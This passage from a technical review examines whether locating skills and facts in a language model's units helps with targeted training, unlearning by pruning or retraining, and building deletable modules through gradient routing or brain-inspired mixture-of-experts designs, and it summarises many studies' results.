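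The units that a skill needs may also be unrelated to what the model has to learn. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single attention head in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B lowers the score on a broad exam by 36.7 points, from 60.4% to about the level of guessing. Removing the same head lowers the score on school mathematics by only 1.3 points. One head cannot store everything the model knows about law, history and medicine, so it probably helps with something that the exam questions share, such as their multiple-choice format. Training that head would be unlikely to teach the model more medicine.

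Another difficulty is that a model may not have a module for a skill it lacks. Prakash and colleagues could look for units to strengthen because their models already solved some of the problems, but ablation can't locate units for a language that a model has never seen.

A model can probably also learn the same skill in many different parts of its weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that many different small changes to a pretrained model's weights would each improve a given task. Its method, RandOpt, makes random changes and keeps those that work best. If good changes are this common, a random set of weights will often contain one. The argument is strongest for tasks that the model can nearly do already, so the choice of weights might still matter when the module is very small or the skill is new and hard.

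A learned skill can be redundant too. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) confined a new behaviour to known parts of an adapter, and removing those parts eliminated the behaviour. But a search for the responsible circuit found several equivalent ones, some of which included parts outside the chosen set. A search based on ablation may therefore not return exactly the parts where training put a skill, even when we know which parts those are.

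These arguments explain why a map could fail to improve learning, but they are weaker as arguments about side effects. If neurons for translation contribute little to arithmetic, freezing them during arithmetic training might protect translation, even when many other neurons could learn arithmetic equally well. *CircuitKIT* found no such benefit in perplexity on Wikipedia text, but that measure could miss damage to a specific skill.

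### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare four ways of training the same model on the same data. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a module could consist of 4,608 MLP neurons, or about 1% of the total. Together they have 56.6 million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 32 on all the MLP matrices has exactly the same number of trainable parameters. (The rank is the width of the two thin matrices whose product LoRA adds to each weight matrix.)

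| Condition | What can change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 4,608 neurons selected for the skill | Tests the map |
| Matched random sets | 4,608 other neurons from the same layers, with similar activity | Shows whether the choice of neurons matters |
| LoRA | 56.6 million adapter parameters | Shows whether the map beats a standard method that needs no map |
| Full training | All 8 billion parameters | Shows the gain and the damage without restrictions |

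The researchers would have to select the module before training, using separate questions. They should tune the learning rate for each condition, since training 1% of the weights may require larger steps than training the full model. They should also save the model at several points during training, so they can compare how much other skills decline for the same gain on the target skill.

The comparison needs several random sets, because some will learn better than others by luck. With 20 random sets, a module that was no different from a random set would have only a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all. The test also needs far more than 100 questions. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 50% is about 1 point, even if their errors are independent.

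In the most informative version, the researchers would train both the arithmetic module and the translation module on arithmetic, then train fresh copies of both on translation. If each module learned its own skill better than the other module did, the difference could not come from one module being easier to train. This design applies the logic of a double dissociation to learning instead of damage.

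At least one of the skills should be one the model can barely perform, because if the model is already close to a solution, training almost any module may be enough to teach it. The tests should include new question formats, so that familiarity with a template isn't mistaken for the skill. To check for side effects, the researchers should measure perplexity and test each of the other mapped skills.

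If training the module produced a larger gain than training the random sets for the same damage, or less damage for the same gain, the map would be useful for training. If the module and the random sets performed equally well and both did less damage than full training, the benefit would come from freezing most of the model, as in *CircuitKIT*. If LoRA did as well as the module, an engineer who only wanted to add a skill would have little reason to map the model first.

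## Removing a skill by pruning or retraining a chosen module

Models have learned no more from training a chosen module than from training random units, but a functional map might still help with removing a skill. Ablation identifies units that a skill depends on, so switching them off permanently should remove the skill. Researchers call this kind of removal unlearning, and developers may want to use it to delete, for example, private addresses that a model memorised or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep.

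### What counts as removal

Suppose a model has memorised the addresses of 100 people. A developer might want to stop the model from giving the addresses, delete them from the weights, or make them hard to relearn.

Researchers test for suppression by asking the model for the addresses in the original wording, in paraphrases and as multiple-choice questions. A model can pass this test by outputting refusals, even if it still stores every address.

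Deletion is harder to measure because nobody can read an address directly off the weights. One test uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Another is to retrain the model on 50 of the addresses and ask for the other 50. One person's address does not reveal another's, so if the model now gives the other 50 correctly, its weights must still have contained them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) turns this into a score, using only facts left out of the retraining:

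$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 72%, the recovery rate is 0.9. If the questions have four options, the lowest realistic rate in this example is about 0.31, because a model that had lost every fact would still guess 25% correctly.

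The amount of training a model needs to regain its old performance matters most when outsiders can download the weights and train them. Deletion does not guarantee that relearning will take much training, because even a model that never knew the addresses could memorise them from a list.

Broad skills are harder to test this way. A model retrained on half of a set of programming exercises can learn from them how to do the other half, so doing well on the other half does not prove that the skill was still there before retraining. A fair test would check whether the model relearns the skill faster than a similar model that never had it.

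Each test also needs results for the retain set, since a model that produces only nonsense has stopped giving addresses too.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tested how cleanly pruning can separate one skill from the rest of a model. Their main procedure removes MLP neurons in repeated rounds:

1. Run the model on text that uses the unwanted skill and on text that represents what it should keep.
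2. Score each neuron by how active it is on the first kind of text relative to the second.
3. Set the weights of the highest-scoring 2% of neurons to zero.
4. Measure accuracy on both kinds of text, then repeat with the pruned model.

The score of neuron $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ on the forget set}}{\text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ on the retain set} + \epsilon}$$

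where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3. One that averages 2.0 on both scores only 1, although it is more active on code, because removing it would probably damage everything. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate the scores after every round because self-repair can bring other neurons into use.

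They pruned OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, four families of language models from 2023 or earlier with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used computer code as the forget set and general text as the retain set, and also the reverse. They also tried to separate Python from programming in general, and removed an image classifier's ability to recognise birds.

In the largest OPT model, reducing accuracy at predicting code by about 80% reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. If an engineer stopped when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code would have fallen by about 35%. Perplexity on code could rise 64-fold while perplexity on general text doubled. That gap is large, but a model with doubled perplexity on general text would be much less useful, because it would give the actual next token half the probability it did before, on average.

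Some skills were easier to separate than others. Birds were easy to separate from other images, and code was easier to separate from general text than Python was from other programming. Separation also depended on the type of unit. In four models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest gap between the drop in performance on code and the drop on general text was 46 to 60 percentage points for MLP neurons and 28 to 47 points for individual units inside attention heads.

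Skills were less separable in Pythia than in the other three model families. Its developers trained it without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills less separable by encouraging models to develop backups for those skills, but they now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised. The families also differ in other ways, so this needs to be tested on two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

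Removing a narrower behaviour harmed general performance less. Pruning reduced the toxic share of GPT-2 Large's comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the toxic share fell from 1.5% to zero, and the score on a broad exam fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

Pochinkov and Schoots point out that the method needs a dataset that captures the unwanted skill, and that it works less well on smaller models. They also cannot tell whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code. They hypothesise that pruning is more likely than other methods to fully remove a behaviour instead of hiding it, but they did not test relearning because of the cost.

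In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026) applied a similar idea to newer models specialised for mathematics or code. The models' performance collapsed completely without the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the task, but removing 30% to 35% of the less critical neurons left much of their performance intact. The collapse is strong evidence that the task needs the neurons in the first group, but it cannot show that they are specific to the task.

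*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) prunes individual weights to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Setting 1,000 chosen weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B changed scores on four tests of language understanding by at most 0.8 points. On one of these tests, which uses yes-or-no questions, telling the model in the prompt not to be sycophantic lowered the score by 5 to 10 points. Pruning random weights, with the same number from each matrix and in each size range, also did almost no damage, so the small side effects come mainly from changing so few weights. The choice of weights affects how much sycophancy the pruning removes.

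### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Most research on unlearning involves retraining part of the model instead of deleting neurons, and much of it assumes that the best part to retrain is the part that stores the information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, can locate the layers a model uses to recall a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers from the clean run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers to 0.5, those layers have restored (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 54% of the lost probability, so they evidently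 carry much of the information.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME to make the model give false answers. ROME replaces a fact by changing the down matrix of one MLP layer. For 652 facts, they compared the effect of tracing at a layer with the success of editing that layer. If the model is easiest to change where it stores a fact, the two should be positively correlated. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where engineers normally apply ROME to this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

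The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result for the edited fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Success varied more in these experiments, but tracing still explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

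They suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what other layers have added. Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry a fact.

The evidence came from short English prompts and two older models, but later work has mostly agreed with it. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. These results give an engineer no good reason to choose one of those layers over the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) still cites the 2023 finding as a reason to doubt that locating a fact is worth the effort. Neither paper repeats the original experiment at scale.

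### When researchers know where the knowledge is

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests current localization methods, and also tests whether localization fails only because those methods find the wrong places.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Three existing methods each chose 10% of the columns in the MLP down matrices for retraining, and a control chose 10% at random. Each column corresponds to one neuron. Because forgetting more usually means retaining less, they measured both throughout the process and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a higher score means a better trade-off. Random columns scored higher than those chosen by any of the three methods in both models. They scored 0.529 in Llama, compared with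 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 in OLMo, compared with 0.508 to 0.542.

The researchers then stored knowledge in a known location. They trained all of the model's weights on the authors to retain, then trained only a random 10% of the columns on the authors to forget. Finally, they made the model unlearn the second group by retraining either the same columns or a different 10%.

Knowing the true location did not improve unlearning. With one common unlearning method in Llama, unlearning scored 0.619 on the true columns and 0.625 on the others. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. With only five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but not a large and consistent one.

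Lee and colleagues also trained the columns directly to reproduce the MLP outputs the model produced before it learned about the authors in the forget set. The wrong columns did this about as well as the right ones, so other neurons in the network can evidently cancel what the original ones contribute.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the value of knowing where information is stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The task was then to remove three groups' details from the models and keep those of the other three.

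The researchers first checked whether existing unlearning methods changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a weight from the true location shows more sign of unlearning than a weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of the three methods, at 0.515. Yet it was almost as effective at stopping the model from giving the addresses as an "oracle" method that could change only the correct weights. Testing the model's answers would not have revealed that SimNPO was mostly changing the wrong weights.

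The difference appeared when the team retrained the models on other people's details and then asked again for the details they had been made to forget. The oracle's model leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO, an imprecise method, resisted retraining as well as the oracle did. Another imprecise method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, while Boglioni and colleagues found that precision helped mainly in tests of relearning, so both results can be right. Two differences in design also favour the oracle in *LACUNA*. Lee and colleagues used the same unlearning method in both locations, whereas the oracle used a different method from its competitors, so its advantage may not come from location alone. Boglioni and colleagues also stored the details to forget and the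 details to retain in separate weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on the authors to retain had shaped all the weights, including those that later stored the authors to forget.

Ordinary training does not neatly separate knowledge within a model. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that precise localization may be unrealistic in models trained this way, and suggest confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training.

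### Targeting the lookup of facts

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the 2023 result reflects how researchers choose what to edit. They studied two Gemma models and a Llama 3 model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

When a model completes "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", it appears to work in two stages. Some MLP layers look up facts about Tiger Woods and add them to the residual stream. Later heads and MLPs then extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Causal tracing and attribution patching measure effects on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected them to identify mainly components in the extraction stage. But if an engineer breaks only that stage, the residual stream still contains "golf", and the model might use it through other components to answer a multiple-choice question.

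To find the lookup stage for sports facts, the team trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. They selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Then they retrained the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, updating either these layers or the same number of parameters chosen by another method.

Editing the lookup layers made the new answers carry over to multiple-choice questions with accuracy more than 40% above the other methods. The team also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Editing random MLPs or all MLPs also worked less well than editing the lookup layers, so the benefit does not come just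 from editing MLPs.

Probes gave a similar result. After edits chosen by causal tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly. The probe results are weaker evidence, because changing a late layer cannot affect the activations in earlier ones. The probes therefore partly measure how early in the model each method made its changes.

The relearning result comes from only one of the team's tasks. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, the original answers returned easily with every method, since a model that relearns "basketball" for half the players can apply it to the rest. For a more varied set of facts, almost none of the original answers returned with any method. The lookup layers' advantage on multiple-choice questions also held for those facts.

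Guo and colleagues also confirm much of the earlier criticism. They found that editing the parts chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching often worked no better than updating the whole model.

### What makes location matter

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also includes a random control, comparing changes to selected components of the model's activations with changes to random ones on questions about hazardous knowledge. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy rose after relearning from 25.9% to 31.6% when the method targeted the selected components, and from 19.9% to 37.6% when it targeted random ones.

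Before relearning, targeting random components produced the lower score, but that score, 19.9%, is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may still have the information needed to identify the right answer and be using it to choose a different one, which would explain why so much of its accuracy returned after relearning.

| Study | What the researchers changed | How they chose it | Main test | Did the choice help? |
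|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | One or more MLP layers | Causal tracing | The edited answer | Hardly at all |
| Lee and colleagues | 10% of down-matrix columns | Known from training | Forgetting against retention | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | 15% of eligible weights | Known from training | Relearning | Yes for email addresses, less clearly for numbers |
| Guo and colleagues | MLP layers for lookup | Probes and patching of intermediate steps | Multiple choice and relearning | Yes, though only one relearning task was informative |
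| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Components of the activations | The method's own ranking | Relearning | Yes |

The location of the edit mattered little when researchers tested only direct answers and retention, but it mattered more when they changed the question format or tried to restore the knowledge. This may be because more changes can hide a fact than delete it. However, the studies also used different units and unlearning methods, so the choice of test may not fully explain the difference. Repeating the experiment by Lee and colleagues with a relearning test would help, because it would change only the measure of success.

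All of this evidence concerns facts, and a skill may behave differently. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) tries to remove mathematical reasoning that a model gained through reinforcement learning. With one unlearning method, updating only selected parts lowered accuracy on hard problems by 3.6 points, from 30%, and left accuracy on school-level mathematics unchanged on average. Updating all the parameters did more damage to other skills. But the drop on hard problems was small, about the same size as the standard error of a single accuracy score, which is about 3.7 points with 150 test problems. As with targeted training, a comparison with full updates cannot show whether the choice of parts mattered.

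### Why breaking a skill is easier than building one

Removing a module can succeed even when training it would fail, because breaking one necessary part is enough to stop a skill. Suppose a word problem takes three steps: reading the numbers, choosing the operation and calculating the result. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the chance of a right answer is

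$$S = r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3$$

When each of the three steps works 90% of the time, $S$ is 0.73, and disabling any one step reduces it to zero. In a weaker model where each step works 30% of the time, $S$ is 0.027, and raising one step to 90% increases it only to 0.081. The model would have to improve at all three steps to become good at word problems, and the module might contain only one of them.

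The goal is also easier to meet when removing a skill than when teaching one, because any wrong answer will do. Far more values of a neuron's weights will break a calculation than will perform it correctly.

The way researchers find modules also favours removal. Pruning is a permanent ablation, so if ablation tests show that a module's units are necessary for a skill and specific to it, we already have good evidence that pruning them will remove that skill and largely spare others. We have no comparable evidence about the effects of training them.

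The advantage disappears when the model has backups, or when many other tasks use the necessary part.

Pruning can only delete what a unit contributes, so it removes a skill only if the chosen units contribute to that skill. Retraining a model to forget can add new computations as well as break old ones, so it can make almost any group of units counteract the skill. This explains how random columns could work as well as the true ones in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

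### Why removal can be shallow

Suppose the neurons that store a fact raise the logit of the right answer by 6. An unlearning method could remove this contribution or train other neurons to lower the same logit by 6. The model's answer would be the same either way, so training only on the answer does not favor removing the contribution over cancelling it.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that a common unlearning method creates neurons that strongly suppress the forgotten answer. Contributions in favour of the answer also grew, often in the same layer. The knowledge was still there, hidden by the balance between the two, and retraining disrupted that balance.

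*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examined vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge, so targeted ablation can delete knowledge that retraining only suppresses, at least when researchers can find the right vectors.

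Relearning tests suggest that unlearning methods often hide knowledge rather than remove it. For facts that models had learned in pretraining, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* found recovery rates above 88% with every method it tested. The problem remained even when the methods were allowed to do much more damage to other knowledge, so the need to protect that knowledge does not explain it.

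Pruning does not guarantee lasting removal either. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned important concept neurons from models that had learned to label names of people and places. After retraining, the models regained high performance, and the concepts had moved to other neurons, which now responded to a mixture of old and new concepts. The rest of the network probably still computed much of the pruned neurons' input, so retraining had to rebuild only part of the skill.

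*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that resistance to relearning depends on whether the weight changes are concentrated in weights that matter for the forget set and avoid those that matter for the retain set. A small change to the right weights can last longer than a large change elsewhere, so the size of the change is not a reliable sign of deletion.

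## Building modules into a model during training

Unlearning would be easier if developers knew exactly which weights held a skill. They can decide this in advance by setting aside part of the network and arranging the training so that the skill develops there. They then don't have to search the finished model for the module, and deleting the module should remove the skill.

### Gradient routing

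Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where a model learns something by controlling which weights each training example can change. To confine knowledge of viruses, for example, a developer would:

1. Reserve some weights for the topic, such as a few MLP neurons in several layers.
2. Label the training examples, or single words, that concern viruses.
3. Run the model on every example as usual, with all the weights taking part in the prediction.
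4. Block the gradient of each labelled example everywhere except in the reserved weights, and let unlabelled examples update the whole model.
5. Delete the reserved weights after training.

The simplest version of the training step is the same as in targeted fine-tuning, except that the mask depends on the example. Suppose a model has one ordinary weight and one weight reserved for viruses. Without a mask, a sentence about viruses would raise the ordinary weight by 0.3 and the reserved weight by 0.2, and a sentence about cooking would raise them by 0.1 and 0.05.

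| Example | Mask for the ordinary weight | Mask for the reserved weight | Change to the ordinary weight | Change to the reserved weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses, labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Cooking, unlabelled | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Deleting the reserved weight removes everything the model learned from the sentence about viruses, but also a third of the change that came from the sentence about cooking. Cloud and colleagues train the model briefly on ordinary text after the deletion to repair such damage.

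### Why unlabelled examples can end up in the same place

Gradient routing is more useful when some texts about viruses are unlabelled, because a developer who could label them all could simply leave them out of the training data. It helps with unlabelled texts through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something about viruses, they also help to predict the unlabelled texts. The model then makes smaller errors on those texts, so the ordinary weights learn less from them.

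Suppose the model has to raise the logit of a right answer by 1. An ordinary weight contributes $o$, a reserved weight contributes $r$, and both receive a gradient proportional to the remaining gap, $1 - o - r$. Nine in ten of the relevant sentences are labelled. The reserved weight changes on every sentence and the ordinary one only on the unlabelled tenth, so $r$ grows about ten times as fast. When the gap closes, $r$ is about 0.91 and $o$ about 0.09, so deleting the reserved weight leaves only 0.09 of the increase. If the developer had discarded the labelled sentences, the model could have learned the full increase of 1 from enough unlabelled ones.

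Absorption requires the reserved weights to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, an older design with one MLP for labelled text and another for everything else. In DEMix, unlabelled examples of the unwanted topic train only the second MLP, and deleting the first MLP removed the topic only when every example had a label.

The comparison used a model with 28 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The unwanted fifth of the data were stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on the topic more than filtering out the labelled stories did, both before and after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing also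 made the model worse at the other stories, increasingly so as the researchers routed more data.

In a larger, 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed the gradient for "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This shows that a module trained with a narrow label can also learn related concepts, which helps when labels are incomplete but makes the module's exact contents harder to predict.

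The largest test, on a model with 700 million parameters, gave less clear results. The researchers routed 20 words such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on general educational text. After the researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and then retrained it on two of the biology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original value for biology and 0.03 above it for general text. This is the intended pattern, but repairing the model on general text would favour general text whichever neurons they had deleted. Deleting a matched random set of neurons and repairing the model in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from routing.

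Absorption also appeared outside language models. In a simple grid game, the researchers trained an agent with separate modules for reaching diamonds and reaching ghosts, then used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of the squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made two changes to the method. The 2024 version blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which also stopped them from reaching earlier parts of the network, and it still let labelled text change some matrices outside the module. The first change was to calculate all the gradients normally and then discard those for the ordinary weights. The new version is called selective gradient masking.

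The second change lets the developer train the model to work without the module. Texts that a classifier confidently identifies as unrelated to the topic are now handled separately.

| Text | Prediction uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently on the topic | The whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Uncertain | The whole model | All weights |
| Confidently off the topic | Ordinary weights only | Ordinary weights only |

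In the main experiment, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment (strict filtering).

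To make the losses easier to interpret, they estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. A penalty of 38%, for example, means the model does as well as an ordinary one trained with 62% as much computation.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
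| Weak filtering | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The new method removed the most biology while preserving more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than strict filtering did. The difference on biology is larger than it looks, because a 99% penalty corresponds to 1% of the computation and a 95% penalty to 5%, or five times as much.

Compared with filtering, selective gradient masking also reduces general ability by more than its penalty of 5 percentage points suggests. The team trained the filtered models for the same number of steps, so those models received more text on other subjects and have negative penalties. A developer who chose masking over filtering would therefore give up 15 to 20 percentage points on this scale.

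To study wrong labels, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unidentified. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unidentified text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unidentified. With filtering, all the unidentified text trains the ordinary weights, so leakage by this measure is always 100%.

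Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny, and Spanish is an easy case because many of its words do not occur in English. Chemistry and biology share much more vocabulary than Spanish and English do.

The team also examined why so little leaked. When they switched off all the masks, new Spanish text produced larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones, which fits the idea of absorption. But both languages changed the ordinary weights by similar amounts, so the size of the changes cannot fully explain the result, and their direction probably matters too.

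For the relearning test, the team retrained the Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they matched an ordinary model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method for finished models | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

This is much better evidence of deletion than most unlearning methods have produced, since the model needed about as much training as models that had never seen the biology articles. But part of its resistance to relearning could come from being somewhat worse in general. In the later stages of retraining, it relearned at a similar rate to a weakly filtered model with the same loss on general subjects.

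However, the module had not learned biology well. The model's penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, probably because labelled articles could train only a small part of each layer. In another version, the team reserved more neurons and let biology articles also update the down matrices and the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The penalty was then 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. The developer could give trusted biologists the complete model and everyone else the reduced one, but a module that learns its subject better is also harder to remove cleanly.

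All of these results are about loss on text. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Shilov and colleagues also expect that someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

### Experts named after brain networks

A developer can also build modules for several broad skills at once, and keep using them instead of deleting them. Some of the researchers behind the language localizer tried this in a mixture-of-experts model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, gave every layer four experts, each with a counterpart in the brain:

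- The language expert corresponds to the language network.
- The logic expert corresponds to the multiple demand network.
- The social expert corresponds to the theory of mind network.
- The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember, imagine or follow a long story.

They started from five ordinary pretrained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They copied every layer four times, including attention, and added a router that sends each token to one of the copies. The copies were identical at first, so all the specialisation had to come from three stages of further training.

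In the first stage, the team trained the experts on 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of the four experts, and only that expert's MLP processed the sentence. In the second stage, the team froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. In the third stage, they trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples without expert labels. This training could have changed how the router divided work among the experts, but the original division largely remained. A few thousand labelled examples were therefore enough to establish a division that lasted through much longer ordinary training.

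On test questions, the router mostly sent arithmetic to the logic expert and social situations to the social expert. On 1,000 short sentences, its tendency to choose the social expert correlated at 0.7 with human ratings of how much each sentence concerned someone's mental state.

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert raised it slightly. This is evidence that the model needs the logic expert for these benchmarks, and that removing just any expert doesn't cause the drop. Removing the language expert lowered performance on every benchmark. Some tasks in BBH, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, depended on several experts.

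The researchers could also steer the model by restricting which experts it used. Its answers were more social with only the social expert active and more logical with only the logic expert active. The researchers showed this with examples but did not measure it on a large set of questions.

The brain localizers gave mixed results on the new models. The localizer for the multiple demand network mainly selected units in the logic expert. The language localizer selected the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones, and the theory of mind localizer did not clearly isolate the social expert. Since the team had trained that expert on social reasoning, this suggests that the weak social results in ordinary models may partly reflect a poor localizer.

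The specialised models matched or outperformed models with the same four-expert design and training data but without the brain-inspired training. The advantage was significant for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but only on some benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter model. AlKhamissi and colleagues report further gains from switching off the least useful expert, but some of these figures use whichever removal gave the best test score, which exaggerates the benefit. Each specialised model also has to store four copies of its layers, even though a token passes through only one of them.

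### Why ordinary experts rarely match subjects

Many large language models already use a mixture of experts, usually to save computation. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens in a standard model of this kind according to the experts that processed them. The groups corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, rather than to subjects such as mathematics or medicine, so the tokens of a single document were scattered over many groups.

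One reason is that the router chooses experts for each token separately. A preposition works in much the same way grammatically in a medical article as in a film review, so it makes sense for the same expert to process it in both.

Another reason is load balancing. Developers want all the experts to be in use, so they add a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

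Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. Suppose there are four experts and the penalty is computed over one article about mathematics. If the router sends the whole article to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If it spreads the tokens and probabilities evenly, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. Training therefore discourages a mathematics expert. But if the penalty is computed over four equally long articles on different subjects and each has its own expert, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty is again 1.

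Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that developers usually calculate the penalty over very few texts at a time, which is close to the first case. But calculating it over more texts is probably not enough to produce subject experts, because Wang and colleagues appear to have done this in their standard model too, and its experts still specialized in types of word.

Other research suggests that word types don't fully describe what ordinary experts do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes these experts as specialists in narrow operations, rather than in subjects or word types. One such operation is closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. These operations resemble the narrow functions of the neuron communities in Llama. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) did find some experts in each layer with more than their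 share of neurons for a given subject, but these experts also contained neurons for other subjects.

### Letting documents define the experts

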